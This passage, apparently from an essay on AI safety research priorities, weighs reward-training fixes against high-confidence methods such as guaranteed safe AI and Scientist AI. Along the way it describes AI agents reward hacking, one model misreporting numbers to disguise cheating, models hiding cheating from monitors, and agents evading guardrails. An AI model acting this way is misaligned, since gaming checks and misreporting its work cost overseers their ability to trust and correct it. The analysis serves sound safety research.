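Many observations of real models come from companies that choose what to publish, or from incidents that became too serious to keep quiet. User reports are an alternative, but they are also selective. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, 9.1% as sycophancy and 43.4% as overeagerness. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical.

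Nobody has verified these reports or counted the tasks that went well, so they cannot show how often agents misbehave. They are also biased toward failures that are easy to notice. A user will notice a deleted folder at once, but may never notice a program that passes its tests by cheating. Reward hacking may therefore make up a small share of the reports either because it is rare or because it usually goes unnoticed. The collection is more useful as a source of realistic situations for new tests.

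Observation also lacks a control group. When OpenAI replaces one model with another, it changes the data, the size of the network, the rewards and the safety training together, so we can't tell which change caused the difference in cheating. A better comparison would use copies of one model that differ only in their reinforcement learning, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with o3. Usually only developers can make such comparisons for their best models. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would deal with the causes.

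The hardest problem is distinguishing a model that has lost its tendency to cheat from one that has learned what graders look for. In 2025, METR warned that penalizing detected cheats might only make the cheating harder to detect. It advised using monitors to find loopholes in the scoring program, then fixing the loopholes without penalizing the model. It also argued that if obvious cheating disappeared, researchers should look harder for hidden cheating.

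If the models have really improved, they should also cheat less in ways that no training monitor could detect, and on tasks they take for ordinary work. Experts should also find less cheating when they examine a sample of successful results in detail, instead of only the suspicious ones. This last check matters because a model's account of its work can mislead. Fable 5.2 misreported numbers, and its account made the cheating look like a grader's mistake.

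## Certainty or the largest fall in expected risk: how to choose research

Nobody can yet tell whether the newest models cheat less because they are better behaved or because they are better at passing tests. Meanwhile, researchers have to choose between improving the reward training that companies already use and looking for a high-confidence method, one that gives strong reasons (ideally a proof) to expect very capable AI to stay safe. Krueger's 2019 remark about "unsafe-looking" approaches came from an exchange about this choice.

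### What Demski and Krueger disagreed about

In the post *Let's talk about convergent rationality*, Krueger asked whether AI systems become more strategic as they become more capable. A strategic image classifier, for example, would try to make all its test pictures show the same thing, because it could then get every answer right. In Krueger's experience, ordinary networks don't do this even when they have the opportunity. Krueger used the name "convergent rationality thesis" for the claim that a capable enough network eventually would. Krueger suspected that this strong version was wrong, partly because designers can build agents that look only one step ahead.

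Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, replied that it was a mistake to decide whether the thesis seemed true and then plan accordingly, because even a 1% chance that it was true would have most of the same implications for planning. Anyone relying on an AI not to become strategic should therefore have "actually-quite-strong arguments" that it won't, or technology that prevents it. Demski did not think atomic bombs had needed such arguments, because nothing about bombs suggests that they might become strategic. But the intelligent things we know from nature are also fairly strategic, which is some reason to worry about AI.

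Krueger basically agreed, but thought the comment hinted at the broader view that researchers should aim for high-confidence solutions to existential risk. Krueger called that "a good heuristic" but thought the real aim should be closer to "maximize the rate of Xrisk reduction", and on that basis recommended relatively more work on making reward modelling safer.

The two positions are compatible, because Demski was discussing how much evidence people need before they rely on an assumption, and Krueger was discussing which research to do. A researcher can work on reducing the faults of reward models and still oppose using them in a system that could cause a catastrophe. In the post, Krueger also makes a demand much like Demski's, that the AI community should act as if the thesis were true until it has overwhelming evidence against it. The remaining dispute is whether partial improvements reduce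 the risk enough to justify taking effort away from the search for something better.

### The comparison in symbols

Suppose 100 researcher-years can go either to safer reward training or to a high-confidence method. The expected falls in existential risk are

$$\Delta_{\text{reward}} = u\,(f_0 - f_1) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{high}} = q\,a\,d$$

Here $u$ is the chance that developers use reward training for the first dangerously capable systems. The failure rate, the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe, is $f_0$ without the research and $f_1$ with it. For the high-confidence method, $q$ is the chance that the research finds it in time, $a$ is the chance that developers then adopt it, and $d$ is the risk it removes if they do.

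Take some invented numbers. Developers use reward training with a probability of 70%, and the research lowers its failure rate from 20% to 19%. The other research has a 2% chance of finding a method with a failure rate of only 2%, and developers would adopt that method 30% of the time. The table shows the resulting fall in risk, in percentage points, and what happens when the assumptions change:

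| Assumptions | Safer reward training | High-confidence method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 70% × 1 = 0.70 | 2% × 30% × 18 = 0.11 |
| Fixes to reward training achieve a tenth as much | 70% × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.11 |
| The search is more promising (5%) and laws make adoption likely (90%) | 0.70 | 5% × 90% × 18 = 0.81 |
| Reward training fails 80% of the time, and fixes lower this by only 0.2 points | 70% × 0.2 = 0.14 | 2% × 30% × 78 = 0.47 |

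With the starting numbers, safer reward training does more than six times as much good as the high-confidence method, because developers already use reward training, while the high-confidence method must still be found and then adopted, and both steps are unlikely. The ranking reverses if the chance of both happening rises from 0.6% to more than 3.9%. People can therefore accept Krueger's aim of reducing risk as fast as possible and still reject the recommendation to work on reward modelling.

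The chance of finding a high-confidence method in time is especially hard to estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers it hopeless to look for a clean solution that works at every level of ability. He argues that researchers tend to find simple, reliable ideas late. For example, they took decades to replace one standard component of neural networks with a simpler one that works much better. One reader replied that discovery is partly luck, so even an idea that takes decades to find on average has perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of being found within a few years. Another answered that a clean solution would probably need several insights.

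Both readers have a point. If a single insight takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to come at any time, the chance of having it within five years is 15%. If the solution needs three insights in sequence, each taking ten years on average, the chance is 1.4%. But if AI systems did research that made each of the three come five times as fast, the chance of having them all within five years would rise to 46%. The case for high-confidence research therefore depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do.

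### Whether one fix among many matters

Suppose AI development can go wrong in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 50%, and any one of them is fatal. The chance of survival is $0.5^{10}$, about 0.1%. A researcher who completely solves one of these problems, however hard it is, only raises that chance to about 0.2%.

However, each fix doubles the chance of survival, so the tenth would raise it from 50% to 100%. How much the first fix achieves depends on whether others follow. The calculation also assumes that the failures are likely and independent. If each of the ten failures has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of survival starts at about 60%, and removing one failure adds about 3 percentage points. If all ten have the same cause, which is present half the time, the chance of survival starts at 50%. Removing one failure then adds nothing, but removing the cause adds 50 points.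 This favours work on shared causes, such as rewards that encourage undetected cheating, over work on individual symptoms.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary fixes can reduce risk when combined. In an online discussion, one guessed that a very large amount of ordinary machine-learning safety research, done very well at the critical time, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another thought this must be too optimistic, because the pieces of work would tend to succeed or fail together.

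The safety researcher Rohin Shah expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve as efforts improve. On such a curve, an improvement that raises a 50% chance of success to 52.5% would raise a 0.67% chance to only 0.74%. For someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that we are near the bottom of the curve and a 10% chance that we are in the middle, the improvement adds about 0.31 percentage points on average, and 80% of this comes from the less likely case. So even a pessimist who is unsure may have reason to work on partial fixes.

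Shah was arguing with Richard Ngo, who puts the chance of doom below 50% but doubts that work such as RLHF reliably helps, even in expectation. Shah found this combination strange, because someone who thinks the outcome could go either way should find many ways to help. But Shah allowed that it could make sense if the world is almost certain either to turn out fine or to end in disaster whatever researchers do, or if people can't tell improvements from changes that make things worse.

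### The case for improving the odds

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates how hard the alignment problem is from how competently people respond to it. The overall chance of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{problem } i)\; P(\text{failure} \mid \text{problem } i)$$

where each $i$ is one possible version of the problem, such as one in which training often produces hidden goals, or one in which it seldom does. People cannot choose which version they face, but they can lower the chance of failure in each. Carlsmith recommends doing whatever lowers the total most, and thinks that safety under the worst possible assumptions may not be the best target for additional resources. This supports Krueger, but only up to a point. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard and objects to strategies that amount to accepting death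 if it is.

In early 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who has led grant-making on AI risk, argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if the safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He compared imperfect safety measures to a bed net with large holes, which may still prevent malaria. The outcome would depend heavily on how accurate the rewards were, and companies had commercial reasons to make them accurate.

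Karnofsky was also encouraged that the best models of the time learned mostly from human text and only a little from reinforcement learning. That reason for optimism is weaker now that models learn much more from reinforcement learning. The commercial reasons remain, but they apply mainly to mistakes that customers notice.

### Why Yudkowsky expects partial fixes to fail

In 2022, Yudkowsky said he would settle for a powerful AI that did some crucial piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he does not demand a proof, or anything close to certainty. He and Karnofsky disagree about whether methods like reward training can achieve even that.

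Engineers usually make things safe by trying them, seeing what breaks and trying again. This doesn't work if a failure kills everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in dangerous ones, and others to come back after a fix that seemed to work. For example, a weak model might behave well because it cannot deceive its overseers, and a stronger one because it is waiting for a better opportunity. If Yudkowsky is right, fixes tested on weak systems leave $f_1$ almost equal to $f_0$.

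Experiments can test part of this claim by checking whether a fix that works on one model also works on much more capable ones. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to help with models that are even more capable. A fix that passes this test might still fail on a system able to take over, and nobody can safely test it on one.

Yudkowsky also argues that a company with a safe but weak system does not stop its competitors from building a dangerous one. Partly for this reason, MIRI's current strategy, as Carlsmith describes it, is a global pause rather than a technical research programme. The pause would be followed by work to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can solve the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but preserve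 access to current, safe applications.

Krueger's priorities have moved in the same direction. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger founded an organisation called Evitable and now calls for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities". This is consistent with the 2019 comment, since someone who wants to reduce risk as fast as possible should switch from research to politics if they come to believe that politics will reduce it faster.

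### When a safer method makes people less careful

A fix can lower the failure rate of a method and still raise the total risk. Suppose reward training produces a dangerous system 20% of the time, but the system misbehaves so visibly that developers release it in only 60% of those cases. The risk is then 12%. A fix that lowers the failure rate to 15% but removes most of the visible misbehaviour might lead developers to release the dangerous system in 90% of the cases where training fails, which would raise the risk to 13.5%.

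Carlsmith imagines explorers in a dark cave with patches of poisonous slime. They have a heat lamp that melts the slime (progress on safety), a weak flashlight to find it (evaluation of risk), and the ability to stop walking (restraint). The danger is that the lamp removes mainly the slime that the flashlight would have found, and the explorers then walk on with more confidence.

This danger is greatest for the penalties on detected cheating that METR warned about, and smaller for fixes that address the cause, such as repairing a faulty test. A developer in a hurry may not look closely at better evidence even when it is available, for example from monitors kept out of training, and improving reward models does not solve that problem.

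### Earlier release

In 2020, Andrew Critch, who studies existential risk from AI, raised the related worry that research into how systems behave in situations unlike their training mostly brings their release forward. Critch assumes that developers release a technology once it is reliable enough. Paul Christiano replied that developers weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If reliability improves, they may accept a somewhat slower system, and the one they release will be more reliable than it would otherwise have been.

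To see the difference, suppose reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by 5 points a year, and research adds 10 points of reliability.

| Rule for release | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 50 (Critch) | Year 10, reliability 50 | Year 8, reliability 50 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 100 (Christiano) | Year 10, reliability 50 | Year 9, reliability 55 |

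The world loses two years under Critch's rule without getting anything safer, but loses only one under Christiano's and gets a more reliable system.

Both rules assume that developers measure the kind of reliability that the research improves. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update, so a reward that discouraged flattery would have made the update safer without speeding up its release. But customers complain when a coding agent cheats on its tasks, and fixing that makes the product easier to sell. Critch's objection is therefore strongest for failures that already hold up sales and weakest for hidden failures that no release test covers.

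### Faster progress in capabilities

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI objected to a common defence of such research, that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In Soares's view, some alignment work can be divided among many people, but the most important part has to happen in sequence, as when one generation of researchers develops an idea and the next finds a better one. If this part took 25 years and dangerous AI were 26 years away, research that brought dangerous AI two years closer would be fatal, even if it also completed 900 researcher-years of the work that can be divided.

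The comparison above leaves out the time lost if research brings dangerous systems forward. Suppose each month lost raises the risk by 0.1 points, and the high-confidence research loses no time. With the starting numbers, reward training would lose its advantage if the 100 researcher-years brought dangerous systems forward by about six months. That would be a large effect for a project of this size, but a single influential result might have that effect, and RLHF did help turn language models into popular products.

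Soares notes that mainstream results are less likely to change much when advanced AI arrives, because somebody else would often have had the same idea a few months later. For the same reason, their safety benefit is small too. If a company would soon have found a fix anyway, an outside researcher who finds it first should count only the effect of having it earlier. Soares has more hope for theoretical work on the nature of agents, but wants those researchers to be careful about what they publish because their work might also speed up capabilities.

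### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is one family of high-confidence approaches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The paper compares this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

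Unlike a typical reward, a safety specification must be something a system can satisfy completely. Once the system has satisfied it, it has nothing more to gain, whereas a policy trained on a reward model can usually keep looking for a higher score. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI, so a reward-trained agent could propose a plan and the verifier could check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, which would cover everything people want in every context. At Level 1, people judge the system by their intuitions, which is close to what reward modelling does. Engineers already write far stricter specifications for narrow tasks, such as preventing a robot from colliding with things. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts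 about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan with $n$ steps that passes the check is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37% if the error rate is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if it is one in a million.

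Critics think the approach fails here. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats these two as the most substantial published criticisms.

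Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first reply is good. The second shows only that such a model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous AI. It doesn't show that people will have one they can inspect in time.

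The main attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, but cancelled the plan. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

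In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs on a large scale. The programme had also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now thinks a timely international consensus is less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In terms of the formula, AI progress has probably raised the chance of finding useful methods of this kind, but the chance that developers will adopt them for the most dangerous systems has fallen.

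Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. On the lower estimate, a perfect method could remove only about a seventh as much risk as before. How much this weakens the case for both kinds of research depends on which risks remain.

### Scientist AI

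*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing reward-seeking agents as the foundation with a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. People could use a Scientist AI to do science, to check the actions that other AI agents propose, and to help design more capable AI safely. Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, also made the argument about the box and the camera.

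Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. It learns from data that keep claims separate from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. This separation should make the Predictor less likely to repeat what people say or to copy their motives.

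The other main safeguard is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. If developers instead published its forecasts and rewarded the ones that came true, the Predictor could earn reward by forecasting a bank run, if the forecast itself frightened customers into withdrawing their money. Training on a fixed set of data removes this incentive, though the Predictor can still estimate what would happen if somebody published a forecast.

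Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a formal case that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They assume that a separate check, called the guardrail, withholds any answer that the Predictor itself rates as too harmful. A dangerous Predictor would therefore have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, or by a very large amount. Their main result is

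$$P(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C\,R$$

Among the Predictors that randomly initializing the network could give, $R$ is the largest share that is dangerous at any level of training error. $C$ is an upper limit on how many times more common training can make dangerous Predictors. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If $C$ were a billion, the bound would be useless because it would equal 1.

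The bound is simple, but showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is hard. Turner objects to counting arguments for danger because training does not pick at random, and this objection applies equally to a counting argument for safety. Bengio and colleagues include $C$ for this reason, and argue that it should be small because training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. Their argument is plausible, but it does not measure $C$. They accept that the network might contain a hidden optimiser that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, but reply that it would still need a rare, coordinated pattern of errors.

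The safety case also does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, misuse by people, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. It gives requirements for a procedure to separate claims from facts, but not a finished procedure. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents do. The proof does not rule this out for agents built on top of the Predictor.

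Developers are more likely to adopt Scientist AI as a guardrail on their existing agents than as a replacement for them. A guardrail would reduce the risk from reward training but not eliminate it. If developers trained an agent to get its actions past the guardrail, the agent might learn to find actions whose harm the Predictor underestimates, as the apple-collecting agent learned to evade its tampering detector. To avoid this, developers would have to keep the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's reward.

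### Dividing the effort

If the only aim is to lower the chance of catastrophe, spreading effort across several approaches has no value in itself, and each new researcher should work wherever they would lower the risk most. The best place to work changes as a field fills up. Suppose that each further 100 researcher-years on reward training achieves half as much as the last, so that successive blocks lower the risk by 0.70, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.09 points. The fourth block would then achieve less than the first block of high-confidence research, which lowers the risk by 0.11 points. The best way to divide four blocks would be three for reward training and one for high-confidence research.

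An individual researcher's choice depends on how much work others are already doing. Large companies spend heavily on reward training and have their own reasons to fix the faults that customers see. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate as a training method, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving thinks these plans could work, but doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is therefore pursuing a portfolio of neglected research ideas.

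A mixture is harder to justify if a high-confidence programme produces nothing useful until it is large. If the programme needs thirty people for ten years, a year's work by three people may be wasted, and the right comparison is between whole programmes. Such a programme also has to start early. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which would leave too little time unless AI does much of the research.

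The two kinds of research can also help each other. A proof checker can supply the reward in training, and ARIA points out that this reward is much harder to hack than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. It prevents many of the tricks that coding agents have used, though it does not help if the statement being proved is the wrong one. AI agents are also now doing some of the mathematical and programming work that high-confidence methods need, and they learned to do it largely through reward training. An agent that cheats in that work could give researchers a subtly wrong specification along with a valid proof. Making reward training safer may therefore be one of the more useful ways to help high-confidence research.

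## The historical record and expert opinion on this research

Any comparison between lines of research depends on guesses about adoption, lost time and how much a fix achieves. RLHF is the one large case where people can check such guesses against events. Safety researchers developed it while believing that it would not be enough for very capable AI, and within about five years companies had built their main products on it. But it is only one case, and people discuss it because it succeeded commercially, while they rarely write retrospectives about safety ideas that companies ignored.

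### Why safety researchers built RLHF

The fullest defence of the work is *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), by the researcher who led the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons. Since 2015, Paul Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to rate its actions, perhaps with AI help, and train it to take the ones they rated highly. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system that behaved well in training might turn on people too quickly for them to correct it. Most machine-learning researchers instead rejected the idea because human judgements seemed too expensive to train on.

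The 2017 results dealt with that objection. The plan was to have a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of something more ambitious by the end of that year, but both schedules were too short by a factor of about 2.5. A team started by Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

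Christiano gives several reasons why this research was worth doing. Debate and recursive reward modelling use the same methods, so somebody had to get those methods working first. He also says researchers can learn more about a failure by building the system and watching it fail than by arguing about it in advance. The experiments on over-optimisation and debate training support this, since they all needed a working method of training against a learned reward.

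But the benefits came later than Christiano had hoped. He expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed a model about 100 times larger. Safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suit small models. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact.

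Ajeya Cotra supported research on RLHF despite expecting plain human feedback to end in an AI takeover. A reader of Cotra's 2022 essay about Magma and Alex asked why safety-minded people worked on RLHF. Cotra replied that the alternative was worse, because companies might have used fully automated rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and waited for the system to become smart enough to be helpful. Human feedback also had to work well before anyone could test debate or recursive reward modelling, and it gave those methods a realistic baseline to beat. But Cotra thought safety researchers should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback, for example by reducing the number of judgements it needs.

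The hope of moving companies away from automated rewards has been only partly fulfilled. Developers adopted human feedback, but by 2025 they were also training heavily on mathematics and code using automatic checks. The argument about testing other methods has held up better.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

Critics think RLHF made chatbots profitable and so hastened the race to build dangerous systems. Christiano guesses that the work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period. At three tenths of a percent, the acceleration would be a little over four days in four years.

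Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google and brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

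Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. People would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

The disagreement shrank once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. They then estimated how much sooner very capable AI would arrive:

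| Who estimated it | What would have to be absent | How much later very capable AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because money inspired by ChatGPT seemed more likely to go directly into building general AI, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT changed the race enormously. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies a speed-up of at least 4 to 8 weeks from RLHF.

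If each month lost adds an illustrative 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, losing 4 to 8 weeks would add 0.1 to 0.2 points. Whether the work was worth that depends on how much risk it removed, which neither side quantified.

A count of weeks also leaves out some of Habryka's worries. He thought that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the smaller laboratories then in the lead, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both companies were committed to it. Another reader expected regulation to become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and sudden breakthroughs can make the public more willing to support regulation.

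Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have gained less time than it seemed to, because companies would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up abruptly. Christiano thought it better for safety researchers to have useful systems to study before the dangerous ones arrived.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to settle

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 did only modestly better, and concluded that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF.

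But the good answers that the first model imitated were apparently model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. The comparison therefore shows what reinforcement learning added to human ratings, not what the ratings themselves added. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models.

Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for its hostility to users. One outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best alternative to RLHF had produced a chatbot that no company could sell. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not.

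Habryka's case gains support from one reader's point that average scores on ordinary questions are a poor measure of how a chatbot handles people trying to provoke it, which a large company cares about a great deal. RLHF may have mattered commercially more because it prevented terrible answers than because it improved typical ones.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed the method. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

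Another critic replying to Christiano's post argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that having a method sooner, or in a different form, can matter a lot, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but having a method sooner is only valuable if people can use it, and for several years the models were too small for the work that was supposed to follow.

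The history of RLHF supports the part of David Krueger's 2019 argument about adoption, since companies readily took up an improvement to a method they wanted to use. It is weaker evidence about repairs such as MONA, whose benefits are harder to sell, and it doesn't show how much RLHF lowered the chance that a very capable system fails.

### Whether safety research adds more than usefulness

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call one version of the critics' worry the "relative progress problem". Society should want safeguards to advance quickly relative to capabilities, but some alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. It can make existing systems more profitable, produce ideas that also help to build stronger ones, or attract people and money that end up in capabilities research. They advise governments and charities to support the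 work that reduces large-scale risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies will fund gains in usefulness themselves.

The ratio of risk reduction to acceleration can mislead because it ignores the size of the benefit. Suppose one project lowers existential risk by 0.5 points but brings dangerous AI two months closer, while another lowers it by 0.05 points and speeds up nothing. The second has the better ratio, but if each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points of risk, the first still lowers risk by 0.3 points overall, six times as much as the second.

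RLHF can also make a model more useful but less safe. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. A tester posing as an anti-AI radical reported that the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, by name. OpenAI then used RLHF again to train the model to refuse such requests. Whether RLHF makes a model safer therefore depends on what the raters reward.

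Their paper is an argument and contains no measurements. One could measure the problem by summarising the general ability of each of many models in a single number, then checking whether a safety score is higher than ability alone would predict. If ability and the safety score had a correlation of 0.9, differences in ability would account for 81% of the variation in the safety score. A developer whose new model scored better on safety could then claim little credit for its safety research. The recent fall in cheating may also reflect greater ability, because the models that cheat least are generally newer and more capable.

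In a cleaner test, researchers would apply a safety method to some copies of a model and spend the same effort making other copies more useful. If both groups became equally safe, the method would have added no more safety than ordinary product improvement.

### What the surveys asked

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, come closest to asking which research deserves priority. They invited 515 researchers, mostly because of their publications, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the subjects they knew and rated individual research areas from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving the area's main problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

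The researchers multiplied the two average ratings and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers:

| Research area | People who rated its importance | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Better ways to elicit what people want | 10 | 3.60 | 3.67 | 43 |
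| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 9 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 63 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 10 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |

This seems to weaken the case for Krueger's recommendation. Formal verification also ranked in the lower half, which weakens the case for high-confidence methods almost as much. The experts mostly favoured evaluating models' capabilities and monitoring their behaviour.

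But the questions were not about the fastest way to reduce existential risk. Preventing an accident that kills 100 people may call for different research from preventing human extinction. The second statement also counts against fields where companies already spend heavily, because another $10 million would change little there, and against programmes that need more than two years.

The ranking is also fragile. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with three ratings of its importance, all of them 5. If one of those three people had answered 3, it would have fallen to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

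Severin Field surveyed a broader group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

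Most of these experts knew too little to judge repairs to reward modelling, since about 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the term. The experts who worried least also knew least about safety concepts. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

Of the people invited to the survey, 10% responded, and 78% of those agreed. Agreement in the whole invited group could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Under the milder assumption that people who agreed were twice as likely to reply, the figure would be about 64%, which is still a majority. The survey is decent evidence that many machine-learning researchers take catastrophic risks seriously, but it doesn't show exactly how many.

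The results of a 2026 poll depended on who answered. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* compares a chosen panel of 14 researchers with volunteers who voted on a public forum. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the volunteers −1.2 on the statement that, at the margin, work on the risk of vast future suffering from AI matters more than work on existential risk. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or digital minds, which probably explains much of the difference.

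About 84% of the volunteers thought that deceptive AIs would evade tools for inspecting a network's internal workings, whereas the panel was nearly evenly split. Several panellists said that the answer depended on details such as whether training pushes the model to evade the tools. A poll that only lets people agree or disagree with such a statement misses most of what an expert could contribute.

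None of these surveys directly asked experts whether reward training, with the fixes now available, will keep very capable AI safe. The reasons a few well-informed people give are more useful here than the percentages, provided readers judge the reasons on their merits and don't treat those people as a representative sample.

### Good behaviour in systems people can still check

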